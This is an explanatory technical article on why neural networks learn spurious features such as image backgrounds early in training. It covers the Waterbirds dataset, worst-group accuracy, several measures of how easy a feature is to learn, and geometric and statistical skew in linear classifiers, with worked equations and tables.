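# Why neural networks learn spurious features early, and when this makes them fail out of distribution

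## Core features, spurious features and failure on changed data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels of a set of examples. The network can come to depend on any property of the inputs that helps with this match, including a spurious feature, which is a property that goes with the right label in those examples but not in general. A network that depends on a spurious feature can classify new examples of the same kind almost without error, then fail on data where the feature no longer goes with the label. Networks often learn spurious features early in training, before the properties that define the classes. Several theories explain why. How long the effects last depends on the data and the training method.

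### The Waterbirds data

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

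The bird is the core feature here, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in training and in every test distribution under consideration. This is also called an "invariant" or "signal" feature in some papers. The background is the spurious feature because its correlation with the label need not hold at test time, even though it predicts the label correctly for 95% of the training set.

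Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on where the classifier will have to work. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) defines invariant features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all the distributions in question, and spurious features as the rest. In photographs from the wild, ducks tend to sit on water, so the background is a fair clue. It becomes spurious once the classifier must also recognize ducks in a forest.

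The two labels and two backgrounds in Waterbirds give four combinations. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts waterbirds on water and landbirds on land as the majority, and waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the minority. In general, the majority group contains the training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority group contains those on which it disagrees. The majority share, q, is the fraction of training examples in the majority group, and is 0.95 for Waterbirds. At q = 0.5 the background carries no information about the label, and at q = 1 they always agree. If the label and the background each take the value +1 or −1, their product averages 2q − 1, which is 0.9 for Waterbirds. The quantity 2q − 1 appears often in the theory. The training set has 4,795 images, so the minority group has only about 240, of which 56 show a waterbird on land.

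### How an average hides the failure

A classifier that uses only the background gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. On new data with the training mixture, it scores 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. It scores 50%, which is chance, on a test set with half of each kind of bird on each background, and zero on a test set in which every bird is on the wrong background. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives the same pattern for a trained network whose output the spurious feature dominates. The network's average accuracy is exactly q (α in the paper), and its accuracy on the minority is zero.

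For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations the model handles worst. A model's accuracy on any test set that remixes the four combinations is a weighted average of its four separate accuracies. It therefore cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, and it equals that accuracy when the test set contains only the worst combination.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is the wider term for high accuracy on data like the training data and low accuracy once the spurious features, or other background properties, change. Nagarajan and colleagues use the common example of cows on grass and camels on sand, with the pairing reversed at test time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, define OOD risk as the largest expected loss over all the distributions that the model should handle, which extends the worst-group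 idea beyond a fixed list of groups. This extension matters in practice because the make-up of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the training method of Deng and colleagues was slightly ahead on the original data but lost about 34.7% in worst-group accuracy when the make-up of the minority group shifted. The paper also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were wrong.

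Real networks also show a gap between average and worst-group performance. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other images, on Waterbirds. They trained one run for a single epoch (one pass through the training set), another for 300 epochs, and a third with a strong penalty on large weights. Because their test set has balanced backgrounds, they reweighted the average to match the training proportions. The last line of the table gives calculated values for a classifier that uses only the background.

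| Model | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| 300 epochs, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Background only | 95% | 0% |

The three trained networks have average accuracies within four points of one another, but their worst-group accuracies differ by more than fifty points. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795 in the average, so misclassifying all of them would lower a network's average by just over one point.

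The network in the first line probably learned almost nothing but the background, though the score alone does not prove it. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one in the training set, so a network that favored the more common label would also miss waterbirds on land. The network trained for 300 epochs classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of the new images in its worst group wrong. It had fitted the rare examples without learning enough about birds to generalize to new images. Such failures can't all be explained by a core feature that carries too little information, because Nagarajan and colleagues found that ordinary training relies on spurious features even in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Theorists study what networks learn, and in what order, in settings simple enough to follow step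 by step.

### Training, loss and margin

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It means choosing the weights that minimize the average loss on the training set, where the loss measures how badly the network does on one example. The average counts every example equally, regardless of group, so at q = 0.95 the majority supplies 95% of its terms.

The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The network outputs a number f(x) for the image x, and the sign of f(x) is the prediction. The product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the output's distance from 0, where the prediction flips. Most of the relevant theory uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3.

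At each step, gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this change from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation. The online version uses each example only once, so the network has no chance to memorize.

With the logistic loss, an example's gradient with respect to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^margin). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3. Suppose a network has learned the background and outputs +3 for water and −3 for land. Majority examples then have a margin of 3 and minority examples a margin of −3, so the factor is about twenty times as large for each minority example. With q = 0.95, there are nineteen majority examples for each minority one,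 so the factors add up to about the same total in both groups.

Learning the background early has two opposing effects on how the network learns the core feature. Most examples no longer push the network to learn about birds, because the background already gives the right answer, but the few examples that the background gets wrong push harder than before. Much of the disagreement over whether early reliance on a spurious feature lasts is about which effect is stronger.

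### A two-layer network and two ways of training it

Most of the proofs concern a network with one hidden layer, far smaller than a ResNet. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write it as

f(x) = (1/p) · [a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₚ·max(0, wₚ·x)]

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and p is the number of hidden units, or neurons. Neuron j multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry in its list of hidden weights wⱼ and adds up the results. The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight aⱼ then determines whether an active neuron pushes the prediction toward +1 or −1, and how strongly. The theoretical data sets replace photographs with simpler inputs, in which a few entries or fixed directions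 represent the core and spurious features and the rest is noise. A neuron whose hidden weights point along the spurious direction detects the background but not the bird.

Feature learning is the movement of the hidden weights toward useful directions like these during training. A network can also fit its training data with almost no such movement. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, describe this case by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, like replacing a curve with its tangent. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a curved function of the input. The random starting weights fix its features, and training only sets how much of each to use. Chizat and colleagues point out that the network and its approximation follow nearly the same path at the beginning of training,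 whether or not they diverge later. If they stay together until the end, training is "lazy", and the network is in the linearized regime throughout. Many papers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after the fixed measure of similarity between inputs that the approximation uses.

The regime depends partly on the size of the starting weights. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights learned the directions that generated the labels. With large starting weights, it fitted the same data while its weights hardly moved, and it did worse on new data. The regime also depends on the factor 1/p in the formula. If this factor shrinks more slowly as the network widens, for instance as 1/√p, a very wide network becomes lazy, whereas with 1/p it need not. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) treats laziness as a by-product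 of parametrization, not a necessary result of great width. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that an imbalance between the weights of different layers can also cause it, even when all the weights start small.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared the linearized and feature-learning regimes. They found that feature learning gives more weight to easy examples, so the network learns examples more nearly in order of difficulty, including on data with easy spurious correlations. A proof for the linearized regime could therefore understate how far ahead a spurious feature gets in a network that learns features. Linearized analysis is still reasonable for the first steps of training, when the approximation is good for any network. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) rely on a near-linear first phase of this kind in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through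 the Lens of Simplicity Bias*.

### The argument in four claims

The common explanation of OOD failure by spurious features runs as follows.

1. The spurious feature is easier for the network to learn than the core feature.
2. The network therefore learns the spurious feature first.
3. This early lead slows or blocks the learning of the core feature.
4. The reliance on the spurious feature that remains after training causes OOD failure.

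Papers often present the four claims together under the name simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit simpler functions before, or instead of, more complex ones. But each claim can hold while the next one fails. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in the NTK regime, the spurious feature grows faster than the core feature at the start of training if its strength is still greater after being scaled down for the imbalance between groups. The paper concludes that the spurious feature's effect will be evident throughout training, but a theorem about initial growth rates does not establish that.

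Whichever of the several competing measures of ease is used, an easy feature must also correlate with the label before training picks it up, so ease alone does not determine the order in which a network learns features. Deng and colleagues prove for their model that when the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label (q = 0.5), the training signal along its direction is zero from the start, even though it is much stronger than the core feature.

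Learning a spurious feature early need not slow the learning of the core feature. In the first phase of the process that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze, both features grow geometrically, with the spurious one far ahead. The core feature is suppressed only later, when the margins on the majority have become large.

A network that is slow to learn the core feature can still learn it fully. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that a simpler spurious feature slowed the learning of the core feature considerably. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, their networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at q = 0.99, but with limited data the delay led to poorer performance. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows,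 and they report the same progression in networks on a partly synthetic benchmark. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network fails in an extreme case. If the minority share shrinks toward zero fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy on the minority tends to zero, even after as many training steps as the network would need to learn the core feature on its own.

OOD failure can also occur when none of the four claims applies. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, the background is uncorrelated with the label even in training, yet the network still fails when the background changes because the same neurons learn both core and background features. They call this effect feature contamination. A drop in accuracy on new backgrounds therefore does not by itself show that a spurious correlation caused the failure.

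## What makes one feature easier to learn than another

The first claim is that the spurious feature is easier for a network to learn than the core feature. Testing this requires a measure of ease, and researchers have proposed at least six. The measures rank many pairs of features the same way, but not all. Some also require training a network, so "easy" may mean nothing more than "learned first".

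### Strength, noise and shape

Signal strength is the simplest measure of how easy a feature is to learn. In the theory's simplified inputs, a feature is a fixed vector v multiplied by +1 or −1, depending on the label or the background, plus noise. Its strength is the length of v. If the background adds ±3 to one entry of the input and the bird adds ±1 to another, the background is three times as strong. A stronger feature changes a neuron's weighted sum more for the same weight and produces a larger gradient. Deng and colleagues state their results in terms of strength.

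Yang and colleagues use the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance of the noise in a feature divided by the squared length of v. This ratio combines how easy a feature is to learn with how reliably it predicts the label. For example, two features of strength 1 whose noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 have ratios of 0.01 and 1. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of the first feature almost always matches the label, while the sign of the second matches it only 84% of the time.

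Neither measure accounts for how the two classes are arranged. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. The paper's harder features are "slabs", in which positive and negative examples alternate in k intervals along a line, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

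Qiu and colleagues measure the complexity of a feature made of ±1 inputs by the computing time that gradient training needs to learn it. Their main example is parity, the product of several ±1 inputs. Its degree is the number of inputs, and parity of degree two is also known as XOR. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree. However, degree is a reliable guide to training time only within one family of functions. The time needed to learn a "staircase" function, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, grows only polynomially with its degree, because each term helps the network learn the next.

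Frequency may also affect how easily a network learns an image feature. Low-frequency components describe gradual changes across an image, and high-frequency ones describe fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures learn from a few low-frequency components, although the many high-frequency ones predict the label better. It is unclear how this preference for low frequencies relates to networks' other preferences. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, distinguish it from the tendency to learn simple statistics of the data, such as class averages, before more complex ones. Both tendencies concern the order in which networks learn, but neither is simply a more general version of the other.

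### Availability and predictivity

A network may prefer a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, which covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify.

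"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" builds inputs from two hidden values, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, and varies their availability (how easily a network can extract them) in two ways. Amplification multiplies a value by a constant before it enters the input. Nesting passes the value through random nonlinear layers, which the network then has to undo. Amplification scales the signal and its noise together, so it leaves the noise-to-signal ratio unchanged. If that ratio alone determined how easily a feature is learned, amplification would make no difference.

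Amplifying one feature had a large effect on which feature networks used. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks were biased toward the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, they were biased toward it even when its predictivity was only 0.85. Because the two features were correlated, an optimal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues counted only the reliance beyond that.

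The excess also depended on the network. It was small in linear models and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units, and it grew with depth. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the feature, so a measure computed from the data alone is incomplete.

The same study turned the hidden values into the colors of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks use backgrounds instead of foreground objects, which are usually smaller. In Waterbirds, the background's area would be a reason to expect, before any training, that the background is easier to learn than the bird.

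### A faint linear cue against a strong XOR cue

The measures rank two features differently when one is weak but simple and the other is strong but complex. Suppose an input has 100 entries. The first is 0.1 times the label. The second and third are each +1 or −1, and their product equals the label. The other 97 are random. The first entry and the product each predict the label perfectly.

| Measure | Faint linear cue | Strong XOR cue | Easier feature |
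|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | 0.1 | 1.4 | XOR |
| Noise-to-signal ratio, after adding noise of variance 0.01 to each entry | 1 | 0.005 | XOR |
| Linear pieces | 1 | 2 | Linear |
| Degree | 1 | 2 | Linear |
| Availability | Weak, but readable without a nonlinear step | Strong, but needs a nonlinear step | Undecided |

In the first step of gradient descent, each hidden weight changes in proportion to the label times the input entry that the weight multiplies, averaged over all examples. Examples that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. For the linear cue, the label times the entry is always 0.1, and about half the examples activate the neuron, so the average is 0.05.

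For the second entry, the label times the entry equals the third entry, which is +1 as often as −1. The average differs from zero only because the neuron starts with a small random weight on the third entry, which makes it slightly more active for one value of that entry than for the other. With random starting weights of similar size, the resulting push is typically about 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of entries. That is 0.04 for 100 entries, close to the linear cue's 0.05, but only 0.004 for 10,000 entries, about a twelfth of the linear cue's push.

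The input length, which isn't in the table, therefore affects which cue gets the larger initial gradient. The initial gradient doesn't determine the outcome either. If the output weights stay fixed, the gradient on the linear weight stays roughly constant at first, while the two XOR weights can strengthen each other and grow geometrically.

Shah and colleagues prove a result for a similar setup, in which a two-layer ReLU network can learn either a linear cue or a three-interval slab. Training reaches a low test error within a constant number of large steps. By then the network relies almost entirely on the linear cue, and the weights on the slab have hardly moved from their starting values. They state that this holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller along the linear cue than along the slab. In this setting, a feature's shape matters more than the size of its gap, though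 the theorem covers one kind of nonlinear feature and one training schedule.

### Digits stacked on photographs

It is hard to count linear pieces for photographs, so Shah and colleagues extended their idea to images by analogy. They made each image by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. The digit was meant to stand in for the linear feature and the photograph for the slabs. There were 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

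To find out which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that it no longer carried information about the label. They then scored how well the network still separated the classes, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Replacing the digit lowered the score to about 0.5 in four standard image networks. Replacing the photograph left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' outputs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, made almost no use of the photographs even though it reached 95.4% on cars and trucks when trained on the photographs alone.

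The majority share q is 1 in this data set, so a network can ignore the photograph without losing accuracy on it. The experiment shows that networks can completely disregard a useful feature when a simpler one always gives the right answer, but not that they would do so if the simpler feature were sometimes wrong. Calling the digit the simpler half is also somewhat imprecise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that studies of this kind turned to partly artificial images because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

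Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network of four fully connected layers on the same images, then tested it after replacing either the digit or the vehicle in each image with one from the opposite class. After ordinary training, replacing the digit produced nearly 100% error, while replacing the vehicle had almost no effect. This agrees with the 2020 result.

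Yunis then made the digit harder to use. A weight matrix has directions, called singular vectors, that can be ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to them. In the first layer, the top two were clearly digit detectors, with little signal from the photograph. Yunis recorded the top three directions of each weight matrix, restarted the network with new random weights, and prevented it from using those directions. Each further round blocked three more directions per matrix.

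Once the digit directions were blocked, the network learned to use the photographs. In later rounds, the wrong vehicle raised the error above 60%, while the wrong digit mattered much less than before. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but error on ordinary new images rose.

The two studies are compatible because Shah and colleagues measured what networks use after ordinary training, whereas Yunis found a response to the photographs only after an intervention. The network still followed the digit when trained with Muon, an optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent directions.

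A network's middle layers might still contain information about the vehicle that its output does not use. To check, Yunis trained a separate linear classifier on the middle layers of five networks at a time to tell cars from trucks. It was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds. This 4.2-point difference is only slightly larger than the reported spread of the late result (3.9 points), so the swap test is much stronger evidence that the later networks had learned something new.

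### Ease as description length

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels of a training set to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first describes a rule that assigns a probability to each label. The sender then transmits the labels with the help of the rule, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the rule gave probability p. A label that the rule predicts with certainty costs nothing, and one that it rates at 50% costs one bit. For N examples,

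total cost = cost of the rule + N × average cost of a label under the rule.

The theory assumes that a network ends up with the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the training labels using it. The rule is described only once, but each example adds bits for its label. When there is little data, a simple rule therefore gives the smallest total even if it makes mistakes. As the data grows, those mistakes add bits until a more complex rule that makes fewer of them gives a smaller total.

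The switch comes when the two totals are equal. At that point, N is the difference in the number of bits needed to describe the rules, divided by the difference in the number of bits each rule needs per label. Suppose the core rule predicts every label with certainty and takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background rule. The background rule is right for a share q of the examples and gives each of its predictions probability q. The 1,000 bits are invented for illustration, but the rest follows from the formula.

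| Majority share q | Cost per label of the background rule, in bits | Examples needed before the core rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.81 | about 1,230 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | about 3,490 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | about 12,400 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The last line describes the stacked digits and photographs. If a simple rule makes no mistakes, more data of the same kind creates no pressure to learn a more complex one.

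To test the theory, Marty and colleagues colored handwritten digits and trained networks to classify whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape determined the label exactly, and the color matched the label in 75% of the examples (q = 0.75). The color is simple to describe but often wrong, so the theory predicts that networks will switch from using color to using shape as the amount of data grows.

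In another version, more data should make networks worse on images from a new source. Shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. The meaning of the colors depended on which of two equally common sources an image came from, so color alone was useless. A column of pixels at the edge of the image identified the source, but a network had to learn 100 different patterns to use it. Combining these patterns with the color gave the exact label. The theory predicts that networks will rely on shape at moderate amounts of data, then switch with more data to this more accurate rule, which fails on images from a new source.

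Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of a rule by training networks. They shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on growing amounts of the resulting data, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the fully trained network did. The sum is small if the unshuffled feature takes few examples to learn.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the unshuffled images, ten times for each training set of up to 500 examples and three times for each larger one. The observed switch point was the training set size at which shuffling one feature in the test images began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across many noise levels and numbers of patterns, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976.

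That is a good result for such a simple theory, though it comes from small networks and one family of artificial images. The theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other, but the networks switched gradually and used both features around the switch point. The theory also predicts only which feature a network relies on at the end of training, given a certain amount of data, not which feature it learns first during a single run.

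### Whether the first claim is circular

If "easier" just means "learned first", then saying that a network learns the spurious feature first because it is easier explains nothing. For this to be an explanation, we need to determine which feature is easier without looking at what happens when a network trains on both.

The number of linear pieces passes this test, because the experimenter fixes it when building the data. Shah and colleagues used inputs with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When one feature was linear and the other 49 were five-interval slabs, the networks used only the linear one. When one was a five-interval slab and the rest were seven-interval slabs, the networks used only the one with five intervals. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature when there were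 249 complex ones. The same networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was removed, so a lack of capacity or data cannot explain the result.

In a further test, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-interval slab could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. The number of pieces, not predictivity, correctly predicted which feature they used.

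We can also measure how easy a feature is to learn by testing how easily a linear classifier can read it from the randomly initialized network. Hermann and colleagues cite Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who found that a network given two equally predictive image features usually came to represent the one that was easier to read in this way. Unlike a count of linear pieces, this measure takes the architecture into account.

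But the influence of the starting weights may not last. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the starting size, even though every version fitted the training data. With Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the range was 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of SGD it vanished. They measured accuracy, not which of two features a network relied on, but their results are a reason for caution about using only the untrained network to predict which features it will rely on after training.

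Description length and training time fall in between, because measuring either one requires training a network. They avoid circular reasoning as long as the network is trained on each feature separately, as in the estimates of Marty and colleagues. Learning curves for single features predict which one a network will use when it has both. This is a substantive finding, but it doesn't explain why one feature takes fewer examples to learn than the other. For parities, theory ties training time to the degree, but nobody can determine a degree for an image feature such as the shape of a duck.

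Spurious features are not always easier to learn than reliable ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple. The colored digits with 100 edge patterns were designed so that the unreliable rule is harder to learn. Researchers therefore need to measure how easily a model learns each feature in a particular data set before using the difference to explain a failure. Biderman and colleagues observe that such work is rare. Researchers describe trained models in great detail, they note, but rarely predict before training what a model will do.

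## Why a linear classifier uses a spurious feature when a perfect one is available

Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) studied tasks in which even a linear classifier can use the core feature, yet ordinary training still produces a classifier that relies on the spurious one. This reliance can't be explained by the spurious feature being simpler than the core feature. Their proofs concern linear classifiers, which output a weighted sum of the input entries. These classifiers have no hidden layer in which to learn features, so the failure must come from the data, the loss and the way training sets the weights.

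### Five conditions for an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues call a task easy if it meets five conditions, each of which excludes a known reason for failure.

1. The core feature determines the label, in training and at test time. If it were noisy, even the most accurate classifier would use the spurious feature for extra information.
2. The core feature has the same distribution at test time as in training, so the test examples are no harder.
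3. Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent. Once we know that a picture shows a cow, the background tells us nothing more about the cow's shape.
4. In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B. This excludes cases in which many weak spurious features together predict every label.
5. The two features occupy separate entries of the input, so a classifier can ignore one and keep all of the other.

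One such task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Nagarajan and colleagues passed each image through 50,000 random ReLU units, which made the classes linearly separable, and appended an entry as the "background". Its magnitude was about a tenth of the norm of the digit's vector. At test time, this entry always indicated the wrong label. Test accuracy fell as the majority share q in the training set rose from 0.5 to 1.

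This test used the max-margin classifier. Among all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the same direction if it runs long enough on separable data.

The failure is puzzling because a max-margin classifier avoids it in the simplest version of the task. The input is (y, B·a), where the label y and the background a are each ±1 and a equals y with probability q, so only four points can occur. With weight v on the core entry and w on the spurious entry, the margin is v + B·w on majority examples (a = y) and v − B·w on minority examples (a = −y). Any nonzero w lowers one of these margins, so the max-margin classifier sets w to zero. This holds for every q below 1, because the max-margin classifier depends on which points occur and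 not on how often.

### Geometric skew

Every core value in the four points has the same size, so fitting a thousand such examples takes no larger a weight than fitting ten. On real images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight norm needed to fit the training set from the core features alone grows with the number of examples. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they take the growth as an observed fact and don't explain it.

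This growth makes the large majority group expensive to fit and the small minority group cheap. Let N be the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of 1 from the core features alone. Let M be the smallest norm that does the same for the minority while keeping the majority on the right side of the boundary. With B = 1, there are two ways to fit the data:

- Ignore the spurious feature. The squared norm is N².
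- Give the spurious feature a weight of 1. Majority examples then have a margin of 1 before the core weights do anything, and minority examples have −1. The core weights must add 2 to each minority margin, which takes a norm of 2M. The squared norm is 1 + 4M².

As an invented example, suppose N is 20 and M is 3. The second way then reduces the number from 400 to 37.

The same numbers give a lower bound on the spurious weight. If its size w is below 1, the spurious feature adds at most w to any margin, so the core weights must add at least 1 − w on every example, which takes a norm of at least 20(1 − w). The max-margin classifier has a norm of at most √37, or about 6.1, because the second way achieves that norm. So w is at least 0.70. When the background of a majority example flips at test time, its margin drops by 2w, which is at least 1.4, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

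Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between M and N a geometric skew. Their theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the spurious weight in terms of M/N. As q approaches 1, the minority shrinks, M/N falls toward 0, and the lower bound approaches 1. As the groups become equal in size, M/N rises toward 1 and the upper bound, N/M − 1, approaches 0.

The effect also appears in non-image data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict obesity from 20 features, such as height, weight and habits. In the original data, the use of public transport was nearly unrelated to the label, and the max-margin classifier classified every test example correctly. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed but only 57.2% accurate where they disagreed,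 even though the other features were still sufficient for perfect accuracy.

### Statistical skew in the two-feature example

Training usually stops long before it reaches the max-margin solution. Even on the four points, which have no geometric skew, gradient descent gives weight to the spurious feature early and takes a very long time to make that weight unimportant.

Write c for the core contribution to the margin, which equals the core weight v, and s for the spurious contribution, B·w. Majority examples have the margin c + s and minority examples c − s. The average logistic loss is

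L = q·log(1 + e^(−(c+s))) + (1 − q)·log(1 + e^(−(c−s))).

Write g(m) for the gradient factor 1/(1 + e^m) at margin m, and let t be the number of steps times the step size. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

dc/dt = q·g(c + s) + (1 − q)·g(c − s)

ds/dt = B²·[q·g(c + s) − (1 − q)·g(c − s)].

The square appears because the gradient on the spurious weight is proportional to B, and each unit of that weight then adds B to the spurious contribution.

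Both weights start at zero, where g is ½ for every example. The core contribution c therefore starts growing at a rate of ½, and the spurious contribution s at ½·B²(2q − 1). The spurious contribution grows B²(2q − 1) times as fast, which is 3.6 times for B = 2 and q = 0.95. The minority margin c − s starts at zero and falls at a rate of 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong from the first step. This happens only when B²(2q − 1) is greater than 1. With B = 1, the minority margin rises from the start.

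As the majority margins grow, the misclassified minority examples account for more of the gradient on the spurious weight. The two groups' opposing contributions are equal in size at about t = 10, and after that the minority's is larger. The table gives the numerical solution of the equations for B = 2 and q = 0.95.

| Time t | Core contribution c | Spurious contribution s | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
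| 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | Wrong, with the margin near its lowest |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Wrong |
| 22 | 1.9 | 1.9 | At the boundary |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.5 | Right |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | Right |

The late values follow from the same equations. Once both margins are large, g(m) is close to e^(−m), and the spurious contribution stops changing when q·e^(−s) = (1 − q)·e^s. The solution is

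s = ½·log(q/(1 − q)),

which is ½·log 19, or about 1.47. The core contribution has no such limit, because both terms of dc/dt are positive. Near the limit of s, dc/dt is about 2√(q(1 − q))·e^(−c), so c grows like the logarithm of t.

The spurious contribution therefore never returns to zero, and it shrinks only slowly relative to the core contribution. The ratio s/c is about a quarter at t = 1,000 and still about a ninth at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, for the exponential loss e^(−margin) on any easy task without geometric skew, this ratio lies between two bounds that both shrink as 1/log t. Both bounds increase with q and equal zero at q = 0.5. This failure is called statistical skew because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs.

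With the exponential loss and B = 1, the equations have an exact solution. The majority margin is log(1 + 2qt) and the minority margin is log(1 + 2(1 − q)t). The two margins grow independently, and the majority margin is larger. The spurious contribution is half the difference between them, and it rises steadily to the same limit of ½·log(q/(1 − q)). In the logistic case with B = 2, it overshoots this limit and then falls back. A misclassified example's contribution to the gradient is bounded under the logistic loss, but under the exponential loss it grows without bound as the example's margin falls.

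In the exact solution, the minority margin is positive at every t above zero, so the classifier gets every training point right, and flipping the background causes no errors either. With B = 2, the classifier stops making errors on the minority at about t = 22. After that, the remaining spurious weight causes errors only if the background is stronger at test time than in training. At t = 100, a background two and a half times as strong as in training would outweigh the core feature. On these four points, statistical skew therefore causes a temporary failure on flipped backgrounds and a much longer-lasting sensitivity to stronger ones. In data with harder core examples, whose margins are smaller, the same leftover weight could cause more errors.

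### Tests with networks on CIFAR-10

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for both skews in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew colored lines across the images, with a different color configuration for each class. Half of the training images had their own class's configuration, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. The network's accuracy dropped by roughly 10% or more when this association no longer held at test time.

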